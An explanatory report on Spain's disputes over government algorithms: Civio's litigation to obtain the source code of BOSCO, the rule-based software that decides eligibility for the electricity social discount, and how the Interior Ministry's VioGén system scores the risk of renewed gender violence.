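# Spain's disputes over government algorithms: the BOSCO electricity discount software and the VioGén gender-violence risk system

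## How BOSCO decides on the electricity discount, and why Civio was refused its code

BOSCO is a program that Spain's ministry for energy and the environment uses to check whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, an electricity discount for people the law classes as vulnerable. Civio, a non-profit foundation in Madrid that combines journalism with campaigns for open government, asked for the program's source code in 2018. The ministry, Spain's transparency authority and two courts rejected the request, but the Supreme Court ordered the code's release in September 2025. Spain's other long dispute of this kind concerns VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for following cases of gender violence. Both disputes are about how far people outside the government can check a program that helps decide what the state does for them.

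Source code is the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. It shows which conditions the program tests, in what order, and what happens when a condition fails. People without the code can still test a program with invented cases if they can run it, but the public cannot do even that with BOSCO because only electricity companies have access to it.

### The right to ask

Civio relied on Law 19/2013, the Transparency Law, which lets anyone ask a public body, without giving a reason, for "contents or documents" in any format that the body made or acquired in the course of its work. Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, set out the relevant articles in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). Article 14 lists twelve interests that can limit access, including national security, public security and intellectual property. None of them blocks access automatically, and the body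 must justify the limit, keep it proportionate, and consider whether a greater public or private interest favours disclosure. Article 15 deals separately with personal data. Under Article 16, if a limit affects only part of the material, the body must hand over the rest unless it would be distorted or meaningless.

A public body has one month to reply to an information request, or two if the request is large or complex, and silence counts as refusal. The applicant can then complain to the Transparency Council (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno), whose *Resolución 701/2018* (2019) dealt with Civio's complaint. The case can then go to a central administrative court, on appeal to the National Court (Audiencia Nacional), and in a few cases to the Supreme Court.

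### The discount and the households that miss it

The discount dates from 2009. After a court ruling in 2016 the government rewrote the rules, and everyone who already had the discount had to apply again. The deadline was originally 8 October 2018, the date the competition regulator CNMC (2018) was still announcing that summer, but it was later moved to 31 December.

As a result, the number of households receiving the discount fell steeply. According to *Spain*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, 2.4 million households had benefited under the old scheme and close to 1.5 million had approval at the cut-off date. An estimated 4.5 million met the conditions. The electricity companies had turned down more than half a million applications. *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* gives Civio's own count of 1.1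 million recipients out of 5.5 million people who might have qualified. At the rates of the time, someone with less than 470 euros a month saved 137 euros a year.

Many of these households never reached the software. Some had not heard of the scheme, and the paperwork put others off. Eva Belmonte of Civio complained to La Marea (2018) that the system was cumbersome and hard to understand, and that the electricity companies themselves handled the first step. AlgorithmWatch blamed BOSCO for some of the half-million refusals but did not say how many.

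Many eligible households still don't receive the discount. The economist Diego Rodríguez (2026), in *El bono social en energía*, estimated that 4.12 million households meet at least one of the conditions, while 1.73 million had the discount in December 2025. Most of the roughly 2.4 million without it are in the poorest three tenths of the population. He put coverage at 41.0% using the ministry's count of recipients and 51.6% using households' answers to the national survey of living conditions. A September 2026 analysis, CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico*, used the same survey and estimated that 2.45 to 2.87 million eligible households go without, with coverage around 30%, which its two economists regard as a lower bound. These figures measure the whole system, from publicity to paperwork, so they can't be used to judge BOSCO's accuracy.

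### What happens to an application

The applicant must first be on the regulated tariff for small consumers, as MITECO's *Preguntas frecuentes*, the ministry's own guidance, explains. Only certain companies, the "reference retailers", offer that tariff, and they also handle the applications. From there the process runs as follows:

1. The household sends its retailer a form with copies of identity cards, the family record book, the certificate of residence and so on, plus the consent of every member over 14 to a check of official records.
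2. The retailer has five working days to enter the details in BOSCO, through the ministry's website. If papers are missing, it has to ask for them first.
3. BOSCO consults the connected databases, which include those of the Tax Agency and Social Security, and compares what it finds with the legal conditions.
4. Within another five working days the retailer sees a field on the screen. The field states either that the applicant meets the requirements for a vulnerable (or severely vulnerable) consumer, or that the applicant does not. A third possible answer is that the check could not be done.
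5. The retailer passes the result on to the applicant, who can take a disagreement to the consumer services.

Under the ministerial order that governs the procedure, in the version the Supreme Court quoted, a retailer that gets the third answer must reject the application and pass on whatever reason the software returned.

A household legally qualifies for the discount if it meets any one of four conditions. The most common is low income. For a person living alone, the ceiling is 12,600 euros a year, which is 1.5 times a public income index of 8,400 euros. Each further adult adds 0.3 to the multiplier and each child adds 0.5, so a couple with two children has a multiplier of 2.8 and a ceiling of 23,520 euros. Disability, gender violence and a few other circumstances raise the limit. The second condition is having an official large-family certificate, regardless of income. The third covers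 pensioners who receive the minimum retirement or permanent-disability pension and have almost no other income. The fourth, added later, covers recipients of the national minimum income. Households with at most half the income ceiling count as severely vulnerable and get a larger discount. Since late February 2026, the discount has been 50% for these households and 35% for others that qualify.

BOSCO applies these conditions as fixed rules, without learning from data or making predictions about people. *The Paradox of Efficiency* (Valdivia, 2022), an article written with Civio's lawyer, describes it as a chain of if-then instructions: if a household's income is below a certain figure, it is eligible; otherwise, it is not. This makes BOSCO far simpler than most of what is now called an algorithm, and in principle easy to check. It also means that a wrong rule gives everyone in the same position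 the same wrong answer until a programmer changes it.

### How the errors came to light

Civio discovered the problem by accident. In 2018 it had built an online calculator with the CNMC, where people could answer some questions to find out whether they qualified and get a partly completed form. More than 300,000 people used it. As Civio recounted in *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions*, some of them wrote back to say that the electricity company had turned them down even though they were eligible according to the calculator.

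A mismatch like that does not show which result was wrong. The calculator might have had a fault, or the applicant might have typed in an income that differed from the Tax Agency's figure. Civio looked at the individual cases, grew suspicious, and asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry eventually handed over the functional analysis, which describes what the program does and how, and a set of test cases, which lists the situations an applicant can be in and the answer the program would give in each.

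These were enough to expose two errors. One was that BOSCO treated failure under one rule as failure under all of them. For example, a widow who lives alone on a widow's pension of 9,000 euros a year does not meet the minimum-pension rule, which covers retirement and permanent-disability pensions, but she qualifies under the income rule because her income is well below 12,600 euros. (The person is invented and the ceiling is today's, but the fault is the one Civio reported.) If she had applied as a pensioner, which is what most people in her position would call themselves, BOSCO would have refused her. AlgorithmWatch described the reverse case, in which a widowed pensioner applied on grounds of income but would have qualified through her pension. Civio's version fits the text of the rules better, but the underlying fault is the same in both.

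The second error affected large families. They qualify for the basic discount at any income, so BOSCO had no need to check their tax records, but it tried to check them anyway. If the family had not consented, it returned the message "Calculation can't be performed", which the retailer passed on.

Both faults were in the design, so someone reading it could find them. But a program can also depart from its design. Valdivia gave the invented example of a programmer who swaps the "greater than" and "less than" signs in a rule, so that it rewards small households on higher incomes. The functional analysis would still look perfect. The test cases would reveal this mistake only if somebody had run them on the program in use and published the results, and they would not cover situations that nobody had thought to list. The documents could therefore prove that BOSCO had errors but could not rule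 out others. Civio reported the two it had found so that the government could correct them, and kept asking for the code.

### From silence to the National Court

The ministry never answered the request of 17 September 2018. It gave reasons only in January 2019, after Civio had complained to the Transparency Council on 27 November. Its energy department said it had not taken on the request because it concerned a computer program, not energy. The IT unit it had consulted, at the Ministry of Industry, argued that source code was not public information because it was a program rather than "contents" or "documents", citing the dictionary of the Royal Spanish Academy. The unit also said that release would endanger public security, personal data and the state's intellectual property, that no other interest outweighed these risks, and that partial release was impossible.

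On 18 February 2019 the Transparency Council rejected most of the ministry's arguments. It found that the ministry had invoked security without even minimal argument, and that knowing how an application is built does not give anyone access to the personal data inside it. It ordered the ministry to hand over the technical documents within ten working days. But it let the ministry withhold the code, solely on intellectual property grounds, reasoning that international treaties protect software as they protect literary works. This is the weak point of the decision, because the Council did not ask what harm releasing this particular code would do, even though a few pages earlier it had quoted court rulings that require proof of harm before any limit on access applies.

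Civio went to court in June 2019. The state's lawyers cited security again, this time with expert reports, and added other limits from Article 14, including economic and monetary policy and the confidentiality of decision-making. Central Administrative Court No. 8 ruled for the state in a judgment dated 30 December 2021, which became public in February 2022. It reasoned mainly that BOSCO serves only one stage of a procedure, while an administrative body makes the decision, which anyone who disagrees can challenge on the basis of the law. The judge also held that the two documents already showed how the system worked and whether it worked correctly, despite the alleged errors. In the judge's view, when BOSCO could not complete a check, it was not refusing the applicant, who simply had to supply papers.

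That account is hard to reconcile with the ministerial order. Under the order, the retailer reads the screen and writes to the applicant, and must reject the application if the check fails. The order describes no official who looks at the case. Civio objected that the judge had assumed, without seeing the code, that the program followed the regulations.

The National Court (Audiencia Nacional) dismissed Civio's appeal on 30 April 2024. In the ruling, *Sentencia en apelación* (2024), the judges agreed that BOSCO was only a tool and that the courts could still review each decision. They added that the case did not cover whether the checking procedure itself was lawful. The two defeats left Civio with 3,500 euros in legal costs. Civio wrote in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* that the Transparency Council had by then stopped opposing release, although the ruling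 still lists it among the parties resisting the appeal.

### The state's reasons and Civio's replies

On intellectual property, the National Court held that public bodies can own rights in software, like other property, and that this would be enough to dismiss the appeal. The ministry had also worried that an outsider could use the code to replicate the application. Civio argued that the intellectual property limit on access exists to protect third parties, and that a public body cannot use its own copyright to keep its work from the public, because then almost everything an administration writes could be withheld. It also noted that Spanish copyright law excludes legal rules and official acts, and argued that BOSCO's code works as the real rule for each applicant because it translates the regulations into a formula. The state answered that anyone can read the conditions in the electricity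 law and the 2017 decree, and that refused applicants only have to prove that they meet them.

This last answer is fair for a single appeal. It works less well for the widow in the example, who has a letter saying she does not qualify and may not know that another rule covers her. It also does not help anyone discover that thousands of people received the same letter.

The concern about personal data is serious, because BOSCO's database holds incomes, family circumstances, disabilities, and whether a person is a victim of gender violence or terrorism, and it connects to other sensitive records. Civio did not dispute this. It replied that the code and the data are separate, and that good practice is to keep passwords and other credentials in configuration files rather than in the code. It wanted only the module that works out who qualifies, and the ministry could leave out the part that connects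 to databases, as Article 16 allows. Neither court considered this compromise on its merits, because Civio first proposed it in its closing submissions and both courts treated it as a new claim that came too late.

The two judgments relied mainly on security arguments. The deputy director of the Ministry of Industry's IT unit wrote a report, dated 4 December 2019, about "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. He argued that an attacker who had the code could find and exploit such a flaw without the ministry's staff noticing, and that no patch or antivirus product would exist to stop it. The attacker could then read or alter personal data, try to reach other databases, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, or use the ministry's image for phishing. The National Cryptologic Centre, the government's authority on the security of its computer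 systems, reported more generally that publishing source code increases the severity of vulnerabilities in any application, and that the danger may extend to national security or public safety if the application handles sensitive information.

Civio answered that only electricity companies can access BOSCO, from controlled environments, and that its documentation describes protocols against improper access. Phishers do not need source code to copy a ministry's logo. Civio also pointed to Radar Covid, the government's contact-tracing app, whose code the state had published during the pandemic without exposing anyone's health data. Civio (2025) later called the two expert opinions "bizarre".

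The security objections had some merit. Attackers do read published code for flaws, and publishing the code of a contact-tracing app is less risky than publishing that of a system connected to tax and social security records. But the Cryptologic Centre's argument, in the passage the first court relied on, applies to all software. If that argument were sufficient, the code of every government program could be kept secret, yet the law requires a judgment on the particular case. The ministry's report was about BOSCO, but the consequences the National Court drew from it would follow from a successful break-in at almost any government server, and the court named no flaw in BOSCO itself. Civio had questioned the person who wrote the Cryptologic Centre's report, and it published those questions among the case files in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. But the National Court held against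 Civio that it had offered no expert evidence of its own to counter the ministry's report, which the judges called conclusive.

Civio then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and on 27 November 2024 it agreed.

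## The Supreme Court's 2025 judgment and what it changed in Spanish law

The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether the state has to hand over BOSCO's source code. Its admission order of November 2024 directed the judges to Article 14 of the Transparency Law, on the limits to access, and Article 16, on partial release. Civio filed its appeal at the end of January 2025.

### The appeal and the hearing

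Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* sets out the three arguments behind the appeal. The first was that the National Court had treated intellectual property as an absolute bar to disclosure, when Article 14.2 required the state to show what harm release would do and weigh it against the public interest in knowing how BOSCO decides. Civio also repeated that copyright did not cover BOSCO, because a program that grants or refuses a right works like a regulation. Finally, it pointed to Italy, where the Council of State ruled in 2019 that the source code of public algorithms should be open to judicial review.

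The second argument concerned partial access, which the lower courts had refused to consider because Civio asked for it too late. Civio answered that Article 16 obliges the state to release whatever parts it can, so a request for the whole code includes a request for those parts. It argued that the state had to explain why it could not separate them from the rest.

Civio's third complaint was that the state had added further limits on access once the case was in court. It wanted the Supreme Court to consider only intellectual property, the Transparency Council's sole ground for withholding the code.

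The Transparency Council was formally Civio's opponent, since Civio was challenging its decision. The Council withdrew when invited to oppose the appeal, and the state's lawyers defended the refusal alone. They argued that the lower courts had already assessed the evidence on security and that the Supreme Court could not reopen questions of fact. They also argued that security and copyright concerns applied to the entire program, so no part of it could be released without harm.

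At the hearing on 8 July 2025, Civio conceded that copyright applies to BOSCO and narrowed its fallback request to the part "or line" of the code that makes the decision. The five judges began deliberating the same day, voted on 9 September and dated their judgment 11 September.

### How the court weighed the interests

The Tribunal Supremo began by rejecting Civio's third argument. Spanish procedural law lets both sides raise new grounds in court, and Civio could have answered them with its own evidence. Losing this point probably helped Civio in the long run, because a judgment confined to intellectual property would have left the ministry free to refuse the next request on security grounds.

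The judges found in a single paragraph that source code counts as public information, which the ministry had denied in 2019. The law covers information that a public body holds, whatever its format or medium, and that includes software. Nobody disputed the point by this stage.

The judges based the right of access on Article 105(b) of the Constitution, which gives citizens access to administrative files. Other rights depend on this one, such as political participation and effective access to the courts, although Spanish law does not class it as a fundamental right. The judges derived from it a principle of "algorithmic transparency", which requires public bodies to give citizens access, "to a greater or lesser extent", to the basic characteristics of the algorithms they use in decisions, or to the source code. They connected this principle with the broader idea of "digital democracy", under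 which the authorities must explain such algorithms in terms that people can understand.

On copyright, the court sided with the state about what BOSCO is. It is a computer program, not a regulation or an administrative act, and copyright protects its code. But owning a right does not by itself justify secrecy. The court put several things on the side of disclosure:

- The code is supposed to translate the legal conditions into instructions, and reading it is how an outsider can check the translation.
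- The discount protects people at risk of energy poverty.
- BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that an applicant does not qualify. The reasoning exists only in the parameters of the code.
- Spain has no independent authority that checks whether such programs work properly.

The state had little to weigh against this. Copyright exists to reward authors and let them recover their investment, but those purposes are weak when a public body that does not compete in a market writes a program because the law requires it. The court thought the remaining risk, unauthorised copying, was easy to reduce. For example, the ministry could forbid the applicant to distribute the code, require a signed undertaking or impose a duty of confidentiality.

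Security was a harder question because the Supreme Court could not revisit the lower courts' finding that release would carry some risk. It could review what they concluded from that finding, and it held that their failure to weigh the interests involved was in itself a breach of Article 14.2. The National Cryptologic Centre had written that disclosure makes the flaws of any application more serious. The court reasoned that this risk would then exist with every release of source code, so accepting it as sufficient grounds for refusal would abolish access to code. The court dismissed the limits concerning inspection, economic policy and confidential decision-making because the National Court had given no reasons for applying them. The personal data rules of Article 15 did not apply because the code contains no personal data.

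The judges added that openness can improve security, because officials take more care over code that others will read and outside experts find flaws earlier. Like Civio, they cited the contact-tracing app Radar Covid. They also cited European recommendations from 2020 that the code of such apps should be public. They considered the risks in BOSCO's case poorly specified and confined to a small operation, which the state itself had called merely auxiliary.

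That last step is the weakest part of the reasoning. The lower courts had accepted that an attacker might use BOSCO to get into the databases connected to it. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding or explain why the danger would be limited to BOSCO. Its stronger point is that the state never described a specific vulnerability that anyone could assess.

The court also gave weight to Civio's role. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case brought by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, that a right to official information depends on the purpose of the request, the public interest of the information, the applicant's role as a watchdog and whether the information already exists. The Spanish judges found that Civio met all four conditions. They also observed that Spanish law is more generous, because anyone may request information, even for private reasons. Ordinary applicants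 therefore have the same right to request code, though their interest may carry less weight.

### The order and its limits

The Supreme Court annulled both earlier judgments and the Transparency Council's 2019 decision, declared that Civio has a right to BOSCO's source code, and ordered the state to provide it. The order covers the whole code, so the court did not have to rule on the narrower request. The court also cancelled the legal costs that the lower courts had imposed on Civio, because there had been genuine doubt about the law.

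The order sets no deadline. It also contains none of the confidentiality conditions that the judges had offered as examples, so it is unclear whether the ministry may attach conditions when it hands over the code. If Civio had to keep the code confidential, it could look for errors, but other programmers could not check its work.

The judgment ends with three statements of doctrine, which guide lower courts in later cases. The first is that access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. The second is that this right matters especially where public bodies automate decisions, above all decisions about social rights. Such systems must be transparent, which "may require, on occasion" giving people access to the source code so they can check it against the rules. The third is that Civio has a right to BOSCO's code.

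The phrase "on occasion" rules out a general right to government code. A public body can still refuse, but it has to name the harm, show that refusal is proportionate and weigh the interest in disclosure. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* describes the ruling more broadly, saying that any public algorithm that affects people's rights must be transparent and that "national security" cannot automatically justify secrecy. The first claim is fair if "transparent" does not always mean publishing code. The second goes further than the case did, because the limit on disclosure that the judges weighed was public security. A police system such as VioGén would involve a stronger security interest than a discount on electricity bills.

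Much of the reasoning also depends on how the court described BOSCO. The lower courts had called it a tool that serves one stage of a procedure. The Supreme Court used similar language once, calling the program "instrumental" when explaining why BOSCO is not a regulation. Everywhere else it treated BOSCO as the decision-maker, because the electricity company has to follow what the judges called its green or red flag. The two descriptions are compatible because a program can determine who gets the discount without legally being a regulation.

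The court drew support from a November 2024 decision of Spain's data protection agency, which had classed BOSCO's result as an automated individual decision under the EU's data protection regulation. The agency sanctioned the ministry for giving applicants no way to have a person review the result, not assessing the system's impact on their data, and not telling them that the decision was automated.

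### Did anyone need the code?

Legal scholars have mostly welcomed the outcome. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, presents it as a ruling that consolidates algorithmic transparency. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, expects it to become a leading case and credits it with settling that government programs are public information. But this researcher in administrative law at the University of Zaragoza also finds little new in the way the court applied the limits, and doubts the legal relevance of political concepts such as digital democracy. (The phrase does not appear in the three statements of doctrine.)

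Tahirí Moreno's main criticism is that the judges got a basic fact wrong. They accepted Civio's claim that without the code it is impossible, or extremely hard, to know how BOSCO decides. He argues that this could be true of a system that learns from data, but that BOSCO applies fixed conditions that leave no room for judgment. If BOSCO has refused an applicant who proves that she meets them, the program is wrong, and nobody has to read the code to know it. He cites another legal scholar, Huergo Lora, as sharing this view.

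Tahirí Moreno argues that the real fault lies in the procedure. Applicants are refused without reasons, a hearing or review by an official. He argues that a civil servant who compared the refusals with the applications would soon have found the errors. A right to public information cannot make up for this, because most people cannot read code and refused applicants need an explanation. European law already entitles them to one. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated decision can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data.

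The judgment contains a partial answer, because the judges stressed that automation multiplies errors and thought that a description of what a program should do cannot establish exactly what it does. Tahirí Moreno's test can settle a single complaint, but it cannot show how many kinds of applicant BOSCO assesses incorrectly.

The history of the case partly supports both sides. Civio found the two known errors without the code, which supports the critics, but it needed the ministry's technical documents to do so. Tahirí Moreno thinks even those were unnecessary. His argument about procedure is stronger, because the judgment gives Civio the code but does not oblige the ministry to give refused applicants reasons or to have an official review their cases.

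### Waiting for the code

By the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, the ministry had not delivered the code. Civio reported this in its review of the year and made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. The delay fits a pattern of noncompliance. The foundation had counted 324 transparency rulings that the central government failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 more at regional and local level.

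Civio's online case documents include the functional analysis, the test cases, the pleadings and the judgment, but no source code. Civio has not announced any findings from the code either. There is still no public answer to the question it began with in 2018, whether BOSCO contains errors beyond the two it reported.

Civio is also using the precedent to seek the AI model that the government of Galicia, in north-western Spain, uses to match unemployed people with job offers. According to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026), both the regional government and the region's transparency commission are resisting its appeal in Galicia's high court. They say that publication would cost them their "return on investment", and they cite unspecified security problems. Civio replies that the Supreme Court has already rejected similar security claims.

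The case for access is good on security, because arguments based on unspecified risk failed in the BOSCO litigation. The investment argument against access also looks weak if the region built the system for its own employment service, and stronger if a company owns it. Tahirí Moreno reads the BOSCO judgment as allowing access even to privately owned software, under conditions that prevent misuse, but he expects ownership to matter a great deal. His argument implies that the need for access should be greater here than it was with BOSCO, since nobody can work out what a system that learns from data will do by reading the regulations.

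### What was already changing

Several of the developments around the judgment began before it. The Transparency Council had abandoned its 2019 position by January 2024, when it issued the first of two decisions that the Supreme Court cites. The judges wrote that they shared the Council's reasons for the change, so on this point the Council influenced the court.

Tahirí Moreno reports that the Council has even gone to court for source code, seeking that of a program the Madrid region uses to draw lots for the boards that select civil servants. On 10 September 2025, one day before the BOSCO judgment, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal. The case is a good test of the doctrine because it involves no social benefit, so the interest in disclosure must rest only on the fairness of the draw.

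Under Article 23 of Law 15/2022, on equal treatment, public bodies are to "favour" mechanisms that take account of bias, transparency and accountability in decision-making algorithms, where this is technically feasible. These mechanisms should cover a system's design and training data, and the article also promotes assessments of discriminatory effects. The passages the court quoted give no one a right to demand anything. The judges used them as evidence that Spanish law leans towards openness, but based the right of access itself on the Constitution and the Transparency Law. Valencia, Extremadura and Galicia had also adopted rules on informing the public about automated or AI systems before September 2025. Galicia's law dates from April 2025, which makes its refusal to share the job-matching model more awkward.

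The judgment contributed the authority of the Supreme Court, so public bodies can no longer plausibly argue that software falls outside the Transparency Law, or that the general danger of publishing code is enough to justify withholding it. Other administrations took notice, including Madrid's city council, which described the ruling as especially relevant to a question that had long divided opinion (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025).

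The judgment does not change the fact that people must know a system exists before they can ask for its code. Civio and a coalition called AI Citizen are campaigning for a mandatory national register of algorithms and automated systems, which the court did not order, so that people can trace and audit any system that affects decisions about rights or public money.

A register would need legislation, and it is uncertain whether that will pass. Civio criticised the government's draft open government bill for covering too much, which risked deadlock while a more urgent reform of the Transparency Law waited. *Novedades destacadas 102* (2026), a professional bulletin from the Consejo General de Colegios de Gestores Administrativos, reports that the government's annual legislative plan also included rules on the use of AI in the central administration, with penalties for AI systems introduced in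 Spain. Inclusion in the plan does not guarantee approval, as the government had approved only 36% of the measures planned for 2025 when it reviewed the year.

Rules of this kind stem more from the EU's AI Act than from Civio's lawsuit, and they might not apply to BOSCO. Tahirí Moreno considers the program too simple to count as AI under the Act, though he notes that another scholar, Ponce Solé, disagrees. The general election of 29 November 2026 is another obstacle, because unpassed bills lapse when parliament dissolves and the next government would have to introduce them again.

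## How VioGén scores the risk of renewed violence

The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, after a 2004 law required the police to follow a protocol for protecting victims of gender violence. Spanish law defines gender violence as violence by a man against a woman who is or was his partner. Police forces, judges, prosecutors, prisons and social services share information through VioGén, so an officer can see, for example, that a violent ex-husband is about to leave prison on a permit. The system also produces a risk score, which estimates how likely the man is to attack the woman again and determines the minimum protection that the police must give her.

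The police were following 106,992 active cases in late November 2026, according to *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026). AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reported about 61,000 in January 2020. The news agency EFE's running count for 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026), has shown 111,166, but this includes "supervised" cases that the police are preparing to close. The growth does not by itself show that violence has increased, because the number of active cases also depends on how many women report and how quickly the police close cases.

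### At the police station

The current rules are in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). When a woman reports that her husband has hit her, the officer first checks whether the couple already has a case in VioGén and opens one if not. The officer then gathers information from the woman, her husband, witnesses, relatives, documents and the officers who went to the scene.

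The officer fills in a questionnaire called the VPR (*valoración policial del riesgo*, police risk assessment), marking each indicator as present, absent or unknown. He must finish it before Ana leaves the station, even if she decides not to file a complaint. He can redo it as new information arrives, for up to 72 hours, until the police report goes to the court.

An earlier version of the form, VPR4.0, had 39 indicators, and its 2019 successor has 35. AlgorithmWatch described four kinds:

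- the severity of the violence, such as whether the man has ever used a weapon
- the man's behaviour and circumstances, including jealousy, sexual abuse, unemployment and drug addiction
- the woman's vulnerability, for instance if she is pregnant, foreign or economically dependent
- aggravating factors, such as assaults by other men.

VioGén is an actuarial tool, meaning it combines the answers to fixed questions using a fixed formula, with weights drawn from past cases. The ministry calls its forms "semi-actuarial" because an officer can change the result, which nobody can do in a purely actuarial system. VioGén doesn't use machine learning. Under the 2025 protocol, the software does not learn from its results, and the cut-offs between levels stay the same as it runs. San Martín Segura, a professor of administrative law, found in *Prevención algorítmica de la violencia de género* (2023)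 that the earlier forms did not learn either, and would count them as AI only in the loosest sense. Researchers have tried machine learning on VioGén's data, but the police do not use it to score cases.

The ministry has published the questions but not the formula. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that the formula gives more weight to the indicators that studies have linked most closely to repeated violence, but he declined to disclose it. This makes VioGén harder to check than BOSCO, because anyone can read in the regulations what BOSCO is supposed to do, but no law states how many points an indicator such as jealousy should add to a VioGén risk score.

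### A worked example

The table shows how such a form can work. The indicators resemble real ones, but the weights are invented, and so is the rule that an unknown answer adds nothing to the score.

| Indicator | Invented weight | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assault in this incident | 3 | Yes: 3 | Yes: 3 |
| Threats or plans to harm her | 3 | Unknown: 0 | Yes: 3 |
| Exaggerated jealousy | 2 | Yes: 2 | Yes: 2 |
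| She has said she wants to end the relationship | 2 | Unknown: 0 | Yes: 2 |
| He has a violent record or an addiction | 2 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| She depends on him financially | 1 | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **11** |

Suppose that 0 to 6 points means low risk and 7 to 12 means medium (these cut-offs are also invented). On the first evening Ana is too frightened to say much, and her case is scored as low risk. The next day her sister shows the police some threatening messages and says Ana had told her husband she was leaving. The officer changes two answers, and the case moves to medium.

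The score depends on the interview as well as the formula. In its protocol, the ministry says the accuracy of its tools is closely tied to the quality of the data officers enter, and it asks officers to mark as few answers as possible "unknown".

### The scale for lethal violence

Since March 2019 the software has also made a second calculation, the H-Scale, which estimates the risk that the man will kill the woman. The ministry separated the two calculations because killings are rare and their warning signs sometimes differ from those of another assault. Depending on the H-Scale result, the software can automatically raise the risk level and mark the case as one "of special relevance". Another combination of answers produces a warning that children in the woman's care may be in danger.

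López Ossorio also declined to tell AlgorithmWatch how his team had built the H-Scale, but VioGén's researchers have published part of the method. They compared 159 cases in which the man killed the woman with 2,000 in which he did not. Thirteen of the 35 indicators were significantly associated with killings, with odds ratios from about 1.5 to 8.1. An odds ratio of 8 means that the odds of a killing were eight times as high when the indicator was present. When the researchers analysed the indicators together, six remained significant.

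These odds ratios are the closest thing to published weights. They measure how strongly each indicator is associated with killings. An outsider cannot use them to recalculate a woman's score, because there are several ways to convert them into points and they apply only to the H-Scale, not to the main calculation for repeated violence.

### What each level brings

At each of the four risk levels, the police must apply the measures for that level and those for the levels below. The table gives the main measures and the deadline for the next assessment if nothing happens in the meantime.

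| Level | Main measures | Next assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A 24-hour police contact number, safety advice, and contact by telephone or in person; the police ask a man with a gun licence to hand over his weapons | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, 90 if not |
| Medium | An interview in person; occasional patrols near her home, work and children's schools; an escort to court if there may be danger; checks that he obeys court orders | Within 30 days |
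| High | Frequent, random surveillance of his movements; a request to the prosecutor for a tracking device; a discussion about moving her elsewhere if the police cannot find him | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection by officers in person; intensive monitoring of his movements; a watch on the children's schools | Within 72 hours |

At the low risk level, most of the help Ana gets is information and advice, and the police may do no more than telephone her. At the medium level, they must interview her in person and occasionally patrol near her home. If a unit lacks the people or equipment for a compulsory measure, the officer must tell someone with the power to assign them and must record the problem in VioGén.

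Officers can raise the risk level set by the software if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but they cannot lower it. This rule makes sense because a death from too little protection is worse than police time wasted on too much. But it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement that officers make the final decision whether or not they agree with the software, since an officer who thinks the level is too high has to keep it.

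A 2014 study found that officers left the automatic result unchanged in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch cited it, as did Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by a foundation that studies the social effects of algorithms. The figure suggests that the formula in practice determined the level of protection for nearly every woman. It doesn't prove that officers trusted the software blindly, since they may have agreed with most of the scores. It also comes from an earlier form, used before the H-Scale existed.

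### How the score reaches the judge

VioGén generates a report that the police must include in the file they send to the judge and the prosecutor. The report lists every indicator with the officer's answer and gives the resulting risk level, but the list does not show how much each answer contributed to that level.

If a case is of special relevance, the software adds a separate notice warning that it could end in a killing and recommending further evaluation through the courts. It adds similar notices for children at risk and for men whom other women have reported before. The recommendation is of little use without specialists to carry out the evaluation. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reported in October 2026 that the units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist, although a prosecutor specialising in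 violence against women called VioGén 2, the current version, a "good" tool.

The score does not bind the judge, but it can influence the ruling. AlgorithmWatch reported that in a 2018 case from Castellón, a judge relied partly on a low score when refusing to stop a father from seeing his two daughters, whom he later killed.

### Following the case

The police reassess an active case with a second questionnaire, the VPER, to measure how the risk has changed. If Ana's case is at medium level or above, they complete the first VPER after the court decides on a restraining order and within 15 days of the original assessment. For medium and high cases of special relevance, they must wait at least seven days. The ministry intends this wait to prevent the level from dropping sharply at a critical time and to allow time for a forensic evaluation. If the man breaks a court order or Ana reports him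 again, the officer goes back to the VPR.

The officer must also tell Ana her risk level, the main indicators behind it and the dangers she faces, and draw up a personal safety plan with her. The police send the result of a follow-up assessment (VPER) to the court only when the risk level has gone up.

Ana's case normally stays active while court measures are in force or the risk is medium or higher. Before closing a case, the police must put it under supervision for at least three months if any of the following applies:

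- the software has marked it as of special relevance or as involving children at risk in the past year
- the level has been medium or higher in the past three months
- the woman made at least two further complaints in the six months after the first.

As an exception, the police can close a case at any risk level if the man is in prison and cannot reach the woman, or if they have been unable to find her for three months. They can also close it if she repeatedly refuses protection, but only when the risk is low or medium and no court measures are in force.

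### From the first protocol to VioGén 2

The ministry issued its first risk protocol in July 2007 and amended it later that year and again in 2008. Further versions followed in 2016 and 2019. The 2019 version introduced the H-Scale, and López Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that the number of extreme-risk cases then rose and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The numbers rose because the new form rated similar situations as higher risk, so figures from before and after 2019 are hard to compare.

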